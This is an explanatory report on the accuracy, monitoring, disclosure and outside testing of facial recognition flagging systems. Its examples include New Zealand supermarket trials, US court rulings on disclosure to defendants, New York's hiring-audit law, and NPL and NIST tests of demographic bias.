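A federal agency in the US can less easily blame its vendor, because OMB wrote its guidance on the assumption that the vendor may reveal nothing. Under the guidance, the vendor has no duty to the person arrested or to the agency, apart from what its contract with the agency says. In Washington, the vendor must provide an open interface and the police force must insist on one. Both can comply with that part of the law even if no independent tester ever uses the interface, in which case nobody knows whether the software makes more mistakes with women.

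## Monitoring alerts once a system is in use

In 2026 the supermarket chain Woolworths New Zealand tested face recognition from four suppliers in a part of a support office that customers never enter. It wanted to know how accurate the matching was and how alerts reached staff. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that the company now uses the technology on customers in two Auckland shops.

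The people running a test like the office exercise know beforehand who is on the watchlist and who is walking past, so they can count every error. In a shop, nobody knows in advance who a customer is. Monitoring therefore means recording what happens to people after each alert and using those records to work out how often the system and the staff are wrong.

Organisations still need to monitor alerts after a good test result, because watchlists grow, vendors update their software and staff get careless. Monitoring also captures the real base rate, which a test on volunteers cannot reproduce.

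### What to record about each alert

| What staff record | What the deployer can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Time, camera and watchlist entry | Which cameras and pictures cause repeated false alerts |
| Score and current threshold | How many false alerts a higher threshold would remove |
| Each reviewer's decision | How many false alerts get past the human check |
| Action taken | How many people staff approached, searched or removed |
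| Later outcome, and the evidence for it | Precision, and the share of approaches that were mistaken |

The score is worth keeping even if staff never see it, because it helps predict the effect of raising the threshold. For example, a shop with a threshold of 90 that has logged scores and outcomes can count how many correct and how many false alerts scored between 90 and 92.5, and so would be lost at a threshold of 92.5. It can do this without access to the model. It cannot predict the effect of a lower threshold in the same way, because a face that scores 88 triggers no alert and leaves no record.

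If there are two reviewers, each should record a decision before seeing the other's. Otherwise the shop cannot tell whether the second reviewer ever catches anything the first missed.

The shop should also record who added each person to the watchlist and on what evidence. Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft* mentions a whistleblower's claim that British shop and security staff had "maliciously" put members of the public on watchlists. Alert records alone would not reveal this, because the software would have correctly matched the face to the watchlist entry.

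### Why the records are incomplete

Staff usually find out whether an alert was correct only if they approach the person. Over ten weeks, the example shop from earlier sections gets about 145 alerts, and its reviewer dismisses 72 of them, including two that were correct. Staff act on the other 73, so the shop can learn that 59 percent of its approaches were justified, but nobody finds out about the two mistaken dismissals.

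The shop also has no record of another five visits by listed people that triggered no alert. If the system began to miss half of the listed people who visit, perhaps because someone had moved a camera, the shop would get fewer correct alerts, and its managers could easily conclude that the cameras were scaring offenders away.

*Key performance metrics* (College of Policing, 2022) describes a way to measure how often a system misses people on its watchlist. A force puts some of its own officers or staff on a test watchlist, sends them through the crowd and counts how often the system spots them. If they walk past 100 times and trigger 90 alerts, the sensitivity is about 90 percent, give or take six points. A shop could do this with its own employees, as long as their watchlist pictures were as poor as the ones it uses for real suspects.

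An alert can also remain unresolved because the person leaves before anyone reaches them. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) distinguishes between alerts that an operator judges true or false on screen and those that an officer confirms by speaking to the person. The distinction is worth logging because an on-screen judgment is only another comparison of two pictures. However, the College's false alert rate counts only alerts judged to be false, so an unresolved alert has the same effect on the rate as a correct one.

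### The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand

One of the largest published sets of shop monitoring data comes from Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind the Pak'nSave and New World supermarkets. It used live face recognition in 25 shops from 8 February to 7 September 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended a trial and ran an inquiry alongside it. His office's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports 225,972,004 faces scanned, 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches.

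The number of scans is of little use for calculating an error rate because the cameras scanned the same people repeatedly. They made about 42,000 scans per shop per day, far more than a supermarket has customers, so the error rate per scan will be much lower than the rate per visit.

The alerts are more informative, but 534 of them were not confirmed matches. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports that staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave. The company says it has "gotten it right over 98% of the time". Whether that is fair depends on the other 525 unconfirmed alerts.

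| Treatment of the 525 alerts with no confirmed match and no known mistake | Calculation | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 1,733 of 1,742 | 99.5% |
| Leave them out | 1,208 of 1,217 | 99.3% |
| Count them as wrong | 1,208 of 1,742 | 69.3% |

(The table assumes that staff had not recorded the nine mistakes as confirmed matches. If they had, no figure would change by more than about half a percentage point.)

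The totals do not show whether staff reviewed and rejected these 525 alerts or never resolved them. If staff rightly rejected them all, the software was wrong three times in ten and the human check caught nearly all its errors. If most were correct matches of people who left before anyone could respond, the software was much more accurate and the check caught far fewer errors. A log of each reviewer's decision would show which of these happened.

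The confirmed matches are also less certain than they sound. Staff approached someone after only about half the alerts (roughly 870), so they must have confirmed more than 300 matches without approaching anyone.

A shopper approached by staff needs to know how often approaches are mistaken, rather than how often alerts are. O'Shea (2024), in *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*, made this point for the watchdog Consumer NZ using preliminary figures. Foodstuffs had reported one misidentification in 1,747 alerts, plus four cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. O'Shea counted all five as mistakes, which is 1 in 175 approaches. With the final count of nine mistakes, the rate is about 1 in 97.

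Even that figure may be too low. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's full report on gaps in the shops' records. In 31 cases, staff approached someone but did not record whether the match was right. In another 73, the notes were unclear about both the match and whether anyone had approached the person. Sagen adds these to 13 known failures of the checking process and calls all 117 failures. That goes too far, because a missing or unclear note does not show that someone was wrongly accused, but Foodstuffs can't count those cases as successes either.

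The error rate would be about 1 in 22 if staff had the wrong person in all 31 recorded approaches, and about 1 in 8 if the other 73 were mistaken approaches too. The true rate is probably closer to 1 in 22, but the records are not enough to confirm that.

Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial for Foodstuffs, attributed all nine mistakes to the human process. But according to Sagen, the inquiry listed poor watchlist images among four causes of one serious misidentification, and said Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began.

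### How much harm the trial prevented

Scarlatti estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16 percent, or around 100 incidents. It attributed about half of this to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away.

O'Shea doubted an earlier estimate that the technology had prevented 130 assaults and abuse incidents, because Foodstuffs had reported only 130 such incidents across all 320 of its shops in an earlier six-month period. The final figures raise the same difficulty. If the 100 incidents prevented were 16 percent of the total, the 25 trial shops would have had about 625 without the technology. The evaluation must have defined harm more widely, or the trial shops must have recorded incidents more thoroughly. The evaluation did include disorderly conduct, so O'Shea's comparison doesn't refute the estimate.

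The comparison group is a more serious weakness. Sagen reports that the shops without face recognition sent in less data as the trial went on, so the evaluators had to rely more on changes over time. Anything else that changed in those months, such as extra guards or a police operation nearby, could account for part of the 16 percent.

If the estimate is right, the trial prevented about eleven serious incidents for every known mistaken approach. If every unclear case was also a mistaken approach, the ratio falls to about one to one. Many people would accept the first ratio and reject the second, so the missing notes make it harder to judge whether the technology was worth using, as well as how accurate it was. In a passage Sagen quotes, the evaluators thought that face recognition most likely makes mistaken approaches more common because staff approach more people.

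### Changing the threshold during the trial

Foodstuffs raised the alert threshold from 90 to 92.5 percent partway through its facial recognition trial. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* says the change followed two harmful misidentifications and that there were no more afterwards. Adjusting the threshold in response to errors is how monitoring should work, but the absence of further incidents is weak evidence that the change succeeded. If the old threshold would have led to an average of two more misidentifications in the remaining months, there was still about a 14 percent chance of seeing none without the change.

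The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* describes the 90 percent threshold as the likelihood that two images match. If that were true, at least 90 percent of alerts should have been correct, but staff confirmed only 69 percent. Either many unconfirmed alerts were correct, or the score measures resemblance rather than probability. A deployer should compare scores with outcomes to find out which, before telling guards that an alert is "92 percent certain".

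The Commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, but his finding covers only the trial as Foodstuffs ran it. Before making the system permanent or adding shops, the company has to bring its written procedures and settings into line with what staff do, and keep reviewing whether the system is justified. Warner adds in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the threshold must stay fixed at 92.5 percent or higher.

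The Commissioner also expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and how it affects staff responses to alerts. The company collected no data on ethnicity during the trial, for privacy reasons, although the best-known victim of a misidentification was a Māori woman. Even with that data, the nine known mistakes would have been too few to compare ethnic groups. Foodstuffs would learn more by also recording the apparent skin tone of people in alerts that staff rejected, which could give it hundreds of cases.

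### What New Zealand's biometrics code requires

New Zealand now has specific rules for such systems. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to older ones since 3 August 2026. Under rule 1, an organisation may collect biometric information only if doing so is effective for its purpose, no alternative with less privacy risk would work as well, and the likely effects on people are proportionate. It must also adopt reasonable safeguards. The code counts misidentification as a privacy risk, including when the risk differs by race, sex, age or disability.

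A shop that cannot yet show that its system is effective may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once for up to six more. It does not have to show effectiveness until the end of the trial, but the safeguards and the proportionality test apply from the first day, so it cannot use a trial as a reason to skip accuracy checks. Woolworths has not said how long its Auckland trial will last.

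Rule 8 of the code requires reasonable steps to ensure that biometric information is accurate before anyone uses it, but sets no error rate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's guidance, *How can you ensure accuracy?* (2025), suggests regularly reviewing the settings so that the rates of false matches and misses are "appropriate for the use case". To follow this suggestion, a shop would have to measure its misses, which it cannot do from its alert log.

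The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *What are your privacy safeguards* calls for testing or other assurance before use and audits throughout the system's life, with more audits at the start and after major changes. A shop may sometimes rely on the vendor's tests, but it has to look at the evidence and consider whether it needs its own, particularly because little face recognition testing has used New Zealand faces.

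One part of the code makes monitoring for bias harder by generally barring organisations from using software to sort people by ethnicity based on their faces. An exception allows this for statistics or research, with ethical approval. Staff can still record the ethnicity they perceive, because the restriction covers only automated sorting.

Foodstuffs South Island, a separate cooperative, cited the North Island trial's effect on repeat offenders when it justified its own trial, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. That effect is reasonable evidence that the technology can work in a supermarket, but it cannot show how often staff in Christchurch will approach the wrong person, because that depends on their own pictures, cameras and care in checking.

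### Australian and British regulators have focused on other questions

In Australia the main dispute has been whether a shop may scan everyone's face without asking. The Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that Bunnings, a hardware chain, had broken privacy law by doing so, and in 2025 ruled similarly against Kmart, which had used face recognition to tackle refund fraud. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed the Bunnings ruling. It accepted that the company could scan faces without consent to combat serious crime and protect people in its shops from violence, but upheld findings that Bunnings had not properly informed its customers.

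None of these decisions set an error rate or depended on how often the software had picked the wrong person. The objection about consent would have applied even to a perfectly accurate system, and a shop with clear signs and a valid exemption can still throw out innocent customers.

Accuracy will matter more in Australia now that the tribunal has accepted some scanning without consent. Bunnings will start its rollout in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. Dino's *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* (2026) describes updated guidance for retailers on consent, the legal exceptions and how companies should govern these systems. In New Zealand, where the code does not generally require consent, Bunnings was already using face recognition in 32 North Island shops by June 2026, according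 to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026).

In Britain, the ICO examined Facewatch and found that it had breached data protection law in eight ways. Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash* reports that the ICO told the company to change how it handled data and to review its policies and risk assessments regularly. The ICO later said that it had not given Facewatch "blanket approval". Campaigners obtained the ICO's letter through a freedom of information request, but the list of required changes was blacked out, so the public cannot tell whether the ICO demanded anything about false alerts.

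The ICO's investigation of B&M over the accusation against Byron Long may show what the regulator expects of shops themselves. The consequences of an alert are becoming more serious. In July 2026 Facewatch announced a service that alerts the police when the most serious offenders on its list enter a shop. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* quotes the company saying that alerts arrive within four seconds. Any human check before the alert must fit into that time. The police would also often be the ones to discover that a person was innocent, so neither Facewatch nor the shop could calculate an error rate unless officers reported back.

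### When to suspend a system

None of these regulators has set a number of false alerts at which a shop must switch off its system. The College of Policing's guideline of at most one false alert per 1,000 people is a target, and a senior officer decides what is acceptable. That rate would be far too loose for a supermarket. Applied to the 226 million scans in the Foodstuffs trial, it would have allowed about 226,000 false alerts, about 130 times the total number of alerts the system gave.

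Other rules give a reason to stop using a system but set no rate at which to stop. New Zealand's guidance says not to use a system if its bias could lead to discrimination and the organisation cannot reduce that risk enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Rule 7 examples* treats a customer's complaint of misidentification as a reason to reconsider the threshold, the watchlist picture and the staff check. The Rite Aid order does set a number, but two wrong outputs only remove the picture from the watchlist, and the rest of the system keeps running.

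A chain could set its own limit in advance, based on approaches, because most of the harm occurs when staff approach the wrong person. Suppose it tolerates one mistaken approach in 100, and suspends the system if staff approach five or more wrong people in any block of 100. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent would break the limit by chance in about one block in 300, while a system with a 10 percent error rate would break it in about 98 blocks out of 100.

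A single shop makes too few approaches to apply this rule. The Foodstuffs shops averaged about 35 each during the trial, and a shop where 5 percent of approaches were mistaken would have had a 17 percent chance of seeing no mistakes. The chain therefore has to pool results from its shops, but the pooled error rate can stay low even if one of the 25 shops is careless. A second rule could require any shop that removes an innocent customer to stop acting on alerts until someone has found the cause.

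During a suspension, staff could leave the cameras on and continue to log and review alerts, but stop approaching people. This would help the chain tell whether a new threshold or better pictures had solved the problem. But customers' faces would still be scanned, so the shop would need to justify that intrusion while getting less benefit from it.

Any limit based on known mistakes also gives staff a reason not to record them. The simplest remedy is to count an approach with no recorded outcome as a mistake. Counting only its nine known errors, Foodstuffs had about one mistaken approach per 100 and would probably never have reached the limit of five. Counting the 31 matches with no recorded outcome as well, it had about 4.6 per 100, and roughly half the blocks would have triggered a suspension. If most of those 31 people really were on the watchlist, staff could have prevented the suspensions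 by recording that.

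## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A shop can keep full records of its false alerts without telling the customers it wrongly threw out anything about them. Three audiences need different information. The person flagged needs to know that a system was involved and how to contest the result. A court needs details of the individual case, including the software, its settings and error rates, and the other people it suggested as suspects. The public and regulators need totals that let them compare organisations using these systems.

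### Telling the person flagged

People cannot contest an alert they don't know about, so the Rite Aid order requires written notices. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. American criminal defendants are often told less. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, says the United States has no common standard on whether police must disclose a face search. Some officers record only that they identified a suspect through "investigative means".

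Courts have also refused defendants' requests to find out whether police used face recognition, calling the requests "too speculative". Lesley cites a 2025 Michigan appeal ruling. Under such rulings, a defendant needs evidence that police ran a search before the court will grant the request.

In Florida, police used face recognition to identify Willie Lynch as a suspected drug dealer and did not disclose this at his trial. The system had given the match only one star for confidence. An appeal court rejected his complaint in 2018 because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the missing evidence would have changed the result.

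### What Francisco Arteaga's lawyers could demand

The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court took the opposite view in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with a pistol. A state intelligence centre searched for his face, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to New York City's police, who chose their own still and returned Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee then picked him out of a set of photographs, as did the shop's manager, who had not been there during the robbery.

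Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items. Prosecutors supplied two, the matching photograph and the list of leading candidates with their scores. The other eleven included:

- the software's name, version and source code
- its error rates, and whether they came from tests or real use
- the original picture and every edited copy
- what the scores meant
- the size and upkeep of the photo database
- the analyst's report and qualifications

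The trial judge refused to order disclosure, reasoning that the search had only produced a photograph and that the witnesses' identifications had justified the arrest. The appeal judges ordered prosecutors to hand over all eleven items. They reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong man, the real culprit was not among the witnesses' options. The material could also point to another suspect or show that the police had investigated poorly. Prosecutors objected that it was only potentially helpful to the defence, but the judges replied that nobody could know whether it would help before seeing it.

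The judges allowed protective orders for trade secrets. They also treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team, so prosecutors had to obtain the material instead of leaving the defence to subpoena it.

Arteaga never benefited from the ruling himself. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not supply the details, largely because the match came from another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. He says another defendant, who was being released because of the ruling, thanked him for it. But public defenders told the New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still telling them to subpoena the material.

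A disclosure order also cannot produce figures that nobody has measured. If a police force has never tested its software on blurry CCTV stills, it has no error rate for those images to disclose.

### The narrower rule in Miles

In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled on the case of Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with a murder in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in nearby CCTV footage and gave police his nickname and Instagram account. Police ran the account's profile picture through face recognition, which returned Miles among other candidates. Even a correct match would have shown only that the profile picture was of Miles, and no witness identified him as the gunman.

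In *State v. Tybear Miles*, the lower courts had ordered prosecutors to supply all 13 items from the Arteaga case. Fasciale (2026), writing for a unanimous court, rejected any "rigid thirteen-item checklist". Prosecutors must identify the tools they used, including the software version, database, operator and key performance measures. They must also disclose how they used each tool, including the original picture, any edits and the resulting matches. The court expects this to be the minimum in most cases. If the other side shows good reason to keep source code or other trade secrets confidential, defendants can get them only by showing a "particularized need". Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know how helpful the source code would be.

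The results already disclosed show why the defence needs the results of every search. In one list of ten candidates, Miles ranked eighth. In another, five pictures of him took the top five places. A lawyer who saw only one list would be badly misled about how highly the software had ranked him. The State Police had no record of a search, so it was unclear where either list came from.

Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted a brief, explained that police may set a low threshold so that the list of possible matches is always full, and that the scores do not measure statistical confidence. If a list names ten different people as possible matches for one face, at least nine are wrong, however high their scores.

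The court left the trial judge to choose a remedy if prosecutors fail to produce the material. Without a serious penalty, such as excluding evidence that resulted from the search, Miles could end up, like Arteaga, with a right to disclosure that has no practical effect.

### Detroit's limits on arrests

Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams requires disclosure and limits what police may do with a facial recognition match. Police wrongly identified Williams as the man who stole from a Shinola store in 2018. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, a Shinola employee who had not been there during the theft picked him from six photographs. The city paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

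The agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) bars Detroit police from arresting anyone, or asking for an arrest warrant, based only on a face match or a match plus a lineup. They need further reliable evidence that is independent of both. They also need independent evidence before they show a witness a photo lineup, since a witness can repeat the software's mistake. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

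The police must attach a report on the search to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if they bring charges. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence. The search report must show the picture before and after editing and list anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light. It must also give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. That number can expose a weak match, because if the database holds six pictures of a man and the software returned only one, the other five presumably looked less like the culprit.

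Each report warns that a match is not a positive identification, and that any result will be false if the culprit's picture is not in the database. Such warnings have not worked well on their own. The ACLU of Maryland says that police had received a similar warning in most known wrongful arrests from face recognition. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, even though the city's 2019 policy barred arrests based solely on a match. The newer rule against relying on a match plus a lineup will therefore probably protect people better than the warning.

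Detroit police now use face recognition far less. They ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update, then 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The decline began before the settlement but became much steeper around the time of the new rules, which the department credits for the drop. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to accuse the wrong person, but also fewer leads on violent crimes, with one in 2025 compared with about 69 in 2020.

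The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) counts searches and leads, and gives the race and gender of the people in the pictures, but does not show whether the leads proved correct. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no statistics on resulting arrests or convictions. It has completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but could not immediately provide a summary. The three misidentifications that led to lawsuits all happened before the settlement, but at nine searches a year, it would take a long time to learn whether each search has become safer.

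### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a law that relies on publication, although it covers software used to score or select job applicants, not to flag people as suspects. Since July 2023, employers using it have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer largely decides whether the law applies to it. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has none of the software the law covers, is relying on this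 exemption or is ignoring the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Existing audits are often uninformative. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The law lets an employer post an audit that pools data from several companies and may include little or none of the employer's own data. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores. Employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

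Most audit reports lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and these gaps can greatly change the result. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 0.8 times the men's, which just meets a common American rule of thumb for fairness. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women. If the software rejected all 50, the ratio falls to 0.53. If the software advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. These extremes are unlikely, but a reader who sees only the 0.8 cannot tell how uncertain it is.

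Enforcement did little to fill the gaps. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A newsletter from the comptroller, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the state's auditors found at least 17 problems among 32 companies where the agency had found one, and that the agency had received only two complaints in two years. The low number of complaints is unsurprising if applicants don't know that software screened them.

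Publishing an audit is not enough, because applicants seldom see it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

A similar law for flagging systems would have the same weakness if it applied only when software "decides" whom to accuse, since nearly every shop could say that a guard decides. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every organisation that uses a flagging system to register it and to give a reason for any exemption it claims. The regulator would then have a list of claims to check. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that the regulator keep all audits in one public place, so that employers cannot quietly replace them.

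### The figures a reader needs

Published results help a flagged person only if they include the right counts. Suppose a chain of shops has these results for one month:

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| People scanned | 100,000 |
| Alerts | 60 |
| Alerts confirmed as correct | 30 |
| Alerts confirmed as wrong | 12 |
| People approached, with a known outcome | 40 |
| Innocent people approached | 10 |

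One in four of the people the chain's staff approached was innocent, yet the chain could truthfully announce an error rate of 0.012 percent of scans. That announcement would not help any of the innocent people show that a mistake was plausible.

Readers need at least three of these counts to work out precision: all alerts, those confirmed correct and those confirmed wrong. Eighteen alerts here are unresolved, so precision is a range, as it was for New York's gunshot alerts. It runs from 50 percent (30 of 60) if all 18 were wrong to 80 percent (48 of 60) if all were right. If the chain published only the number of alerts and the 12 known mistakes, readers could work out the upper figure but not the lower one. The two counts of people approached are worth adding because they show how often staff confront the wrong person. Readers also need the software version, the threshold and the length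 of the watchlist to compare one month or one chain with another.

The deployer must also explain what it accepts as confirmation that a match was correct. For police searches after a crime, confirmation should come from evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face. A force that accepted guilty pleas as confirmation would record Arteaga's match as correct, although he pleaded guilty after years in jail and without the material his lawyers had won the right to see.

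A court needs the details of the individual case as well as the system's overall figures, because even when these are good, they describe only the average alert. If the picture in one case is much darker than usual, the chance that the match is right may be far below the published precision.

### Whether disclosure helps offenders

Police and shops can reasonably object that some disclosures help people avoid detection. A wanted man who learns that he is on a watchlist can stay away from the cameras. A school that published the angles at which its gun detector misses a pistol would help an attacker get one past it. Banks have an especially strong case for secrecy, because a customer who hears of a money-laundering investigation can move the money. In Britain, bank staff who tip off such a customer can be committing a crime.

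The objection is much weaker against publishing totals. Knowing that 12 of 60 alerts were wrong does not help a shoplifter get past a camera. The objection also does not justify withholding the details of a search from someone the police have already charged, since he knows he is a suspect. If those details would reveal a weakness that others could exploit, a judge can restrict who sees them, as the New Jersey courts allow for trade secrets.

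Shops have less reason than police to hide a watchlist entry from the person on it. A thief who learns he is on the list may stay away, which is partly what the shop wants. An innocent person who learns of the entry can ask the shop to correct the mistake before a guard confronts them.

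## What a deployer can learn by testing from the outside

A deployer can measure how often a flagging system is wrong without seeing inside it, because the error rate depends only on the system's inputs and outputs. An inspector can check a shop's scales with known weights, without the manufacturer's drawings. Similarly, a police force can send people whose identities it knows past a camera and count the alerts.

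A deployer would need this test even if it had access to the model. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a face recognition model typically contains tens of millions of numbers. Nobody can work out its error rate by reading them, so even an engineer with the full code would have to run the software on faces and count its mistakes. The deployer can do that without the code, and it has the cameras, lighting and crowds with which the software is used. An outside test could also provide the independent verification that the Court of Appeal found missing in South Wales.

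Alsayed (2026) argues in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* that an auditor can also test for bias by comparing groups using only a system's outputs and confidence scores. In Alsayed's example, a classifier with 75 percent accuracy had false positive rates that ranged from 25 to 46 percent across age groups.

### Testing with people whose identity is known

To measure both kinds of error, a tester needs people who are on the watchlist and people who are not. The same volunteers can serve as both if the tester changes the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) used this method to test the NEC software of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff.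 Staff scanned barcodes on the volunteers' badges after each walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

Mansfield then replayed the video against a list of about 178,000 police photographs of other people, so any alert for a volunteer was false. He added the volunteers' own pictures to the list and replayed the video again, counting any walk without a correct alert as a miss. Each of the roughly 4,000 walks helped to measure both the false positive rate and the sensitivity. He ignored alerts for passers-by because nobody knew who they were.

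With recorded video, he could also repeat the test at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate with 178,000 images | Estimate for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | no false alerts | below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | about 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | about 1 in 1,500 |

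Settings other than the threshold also affect the results. When Mansfield let the software accept slightly poorer views of a face, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85 to 89 percent, and false alerts rose from ten to twelve.

Testing on real streets revealed problems that a test in an empty room would have missed. In Cardiff the heat made the cameras fail, and the system recognised far fewer people with the replacement until Mansfield changed the settings. On the most crowded day in Oxford Street, the system recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm on 77 percent of their walks and taller volunteers on 91 percent, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter ones.

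A test can measure only the errors its design allows. Mansfield also tried searches of stored photographs, like those police run after a crime, and the right person ranked first every time. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes this as "no demographic performance variation". But everyone in those searches had a picture in the database, and there was no threshold, so the searches could not produce a false positive rate. When Mansfield measured how strongly volunteers resembled other people in the database, 17 volunteers had a false match scoring at least 0.56. Eleven of the 17 were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only about a quarter of the searches.

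### How NIST tests sealed software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of face recognition products from the outside. Companies submit their software but reveal little about their methods or training data. NIST runs the software on large collections of pictures that it keeps private, so vendors are unlikely to have tuned their products to those pictures. The Federation of American Scientists reports that NIST compares demographic groups by measuring missed matches on more than a million pairs of pictures of the same person and false matches on more than a billion pairs of pictures of different people.

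The best products make few errors on good photographs. As of 30 March 2026, the leading system for comparing two police mugshots missed about 1 true match in 500 when set to accept one false match in a million. Policing Insight reports that the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard all miss fewer than 1 percent of people when the false positive rate is 0.3 percent.

False matches are much more common for some groups than for others. Among the ten best systems in March 2025, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The top system wrongly matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

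Some of these ratios are probably too high. NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Estimates for small groups, such as women over 65 from one region, are noisy. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups. But his company stands to gain from a low figure, and outsiders cannot check it. Noise alone is also unlikely to explain a 23-fold average across ten products.

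NIST began its demographic tests in 2019, and those first results are now out of date as a guide to what a deployer can buy. The error rate in mugshot searches fell by about four-fifths between 2020 and 2025, but the differences between demographic groups remain.

NIST's test pictures resemble those taken at passport checks, not frames from a shop's ceiling camera. Even a modest drop in picture quality has a large effect on accuracy. The system that did best on mugshots missed about 1 person in 30 when comparing pictures from a kiosk with visa photos. A shop can use NIST's results to rule out bad products, but not to predict its own error rate.

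### The algorithm behind the UK police database

Tests with the volunteers' photographs from 2022 also revealed a serious bias in the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, covers an algorithm made by Cognitec. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture in a test database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people who did not.

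When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right picture first in all but three searches. In searches for people who were not in the database, any candidate the software returned was an innocent person. The next table shows how often this happened at each threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
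|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 3.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men. The rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, so nearly all of the problem for Black people affected women.

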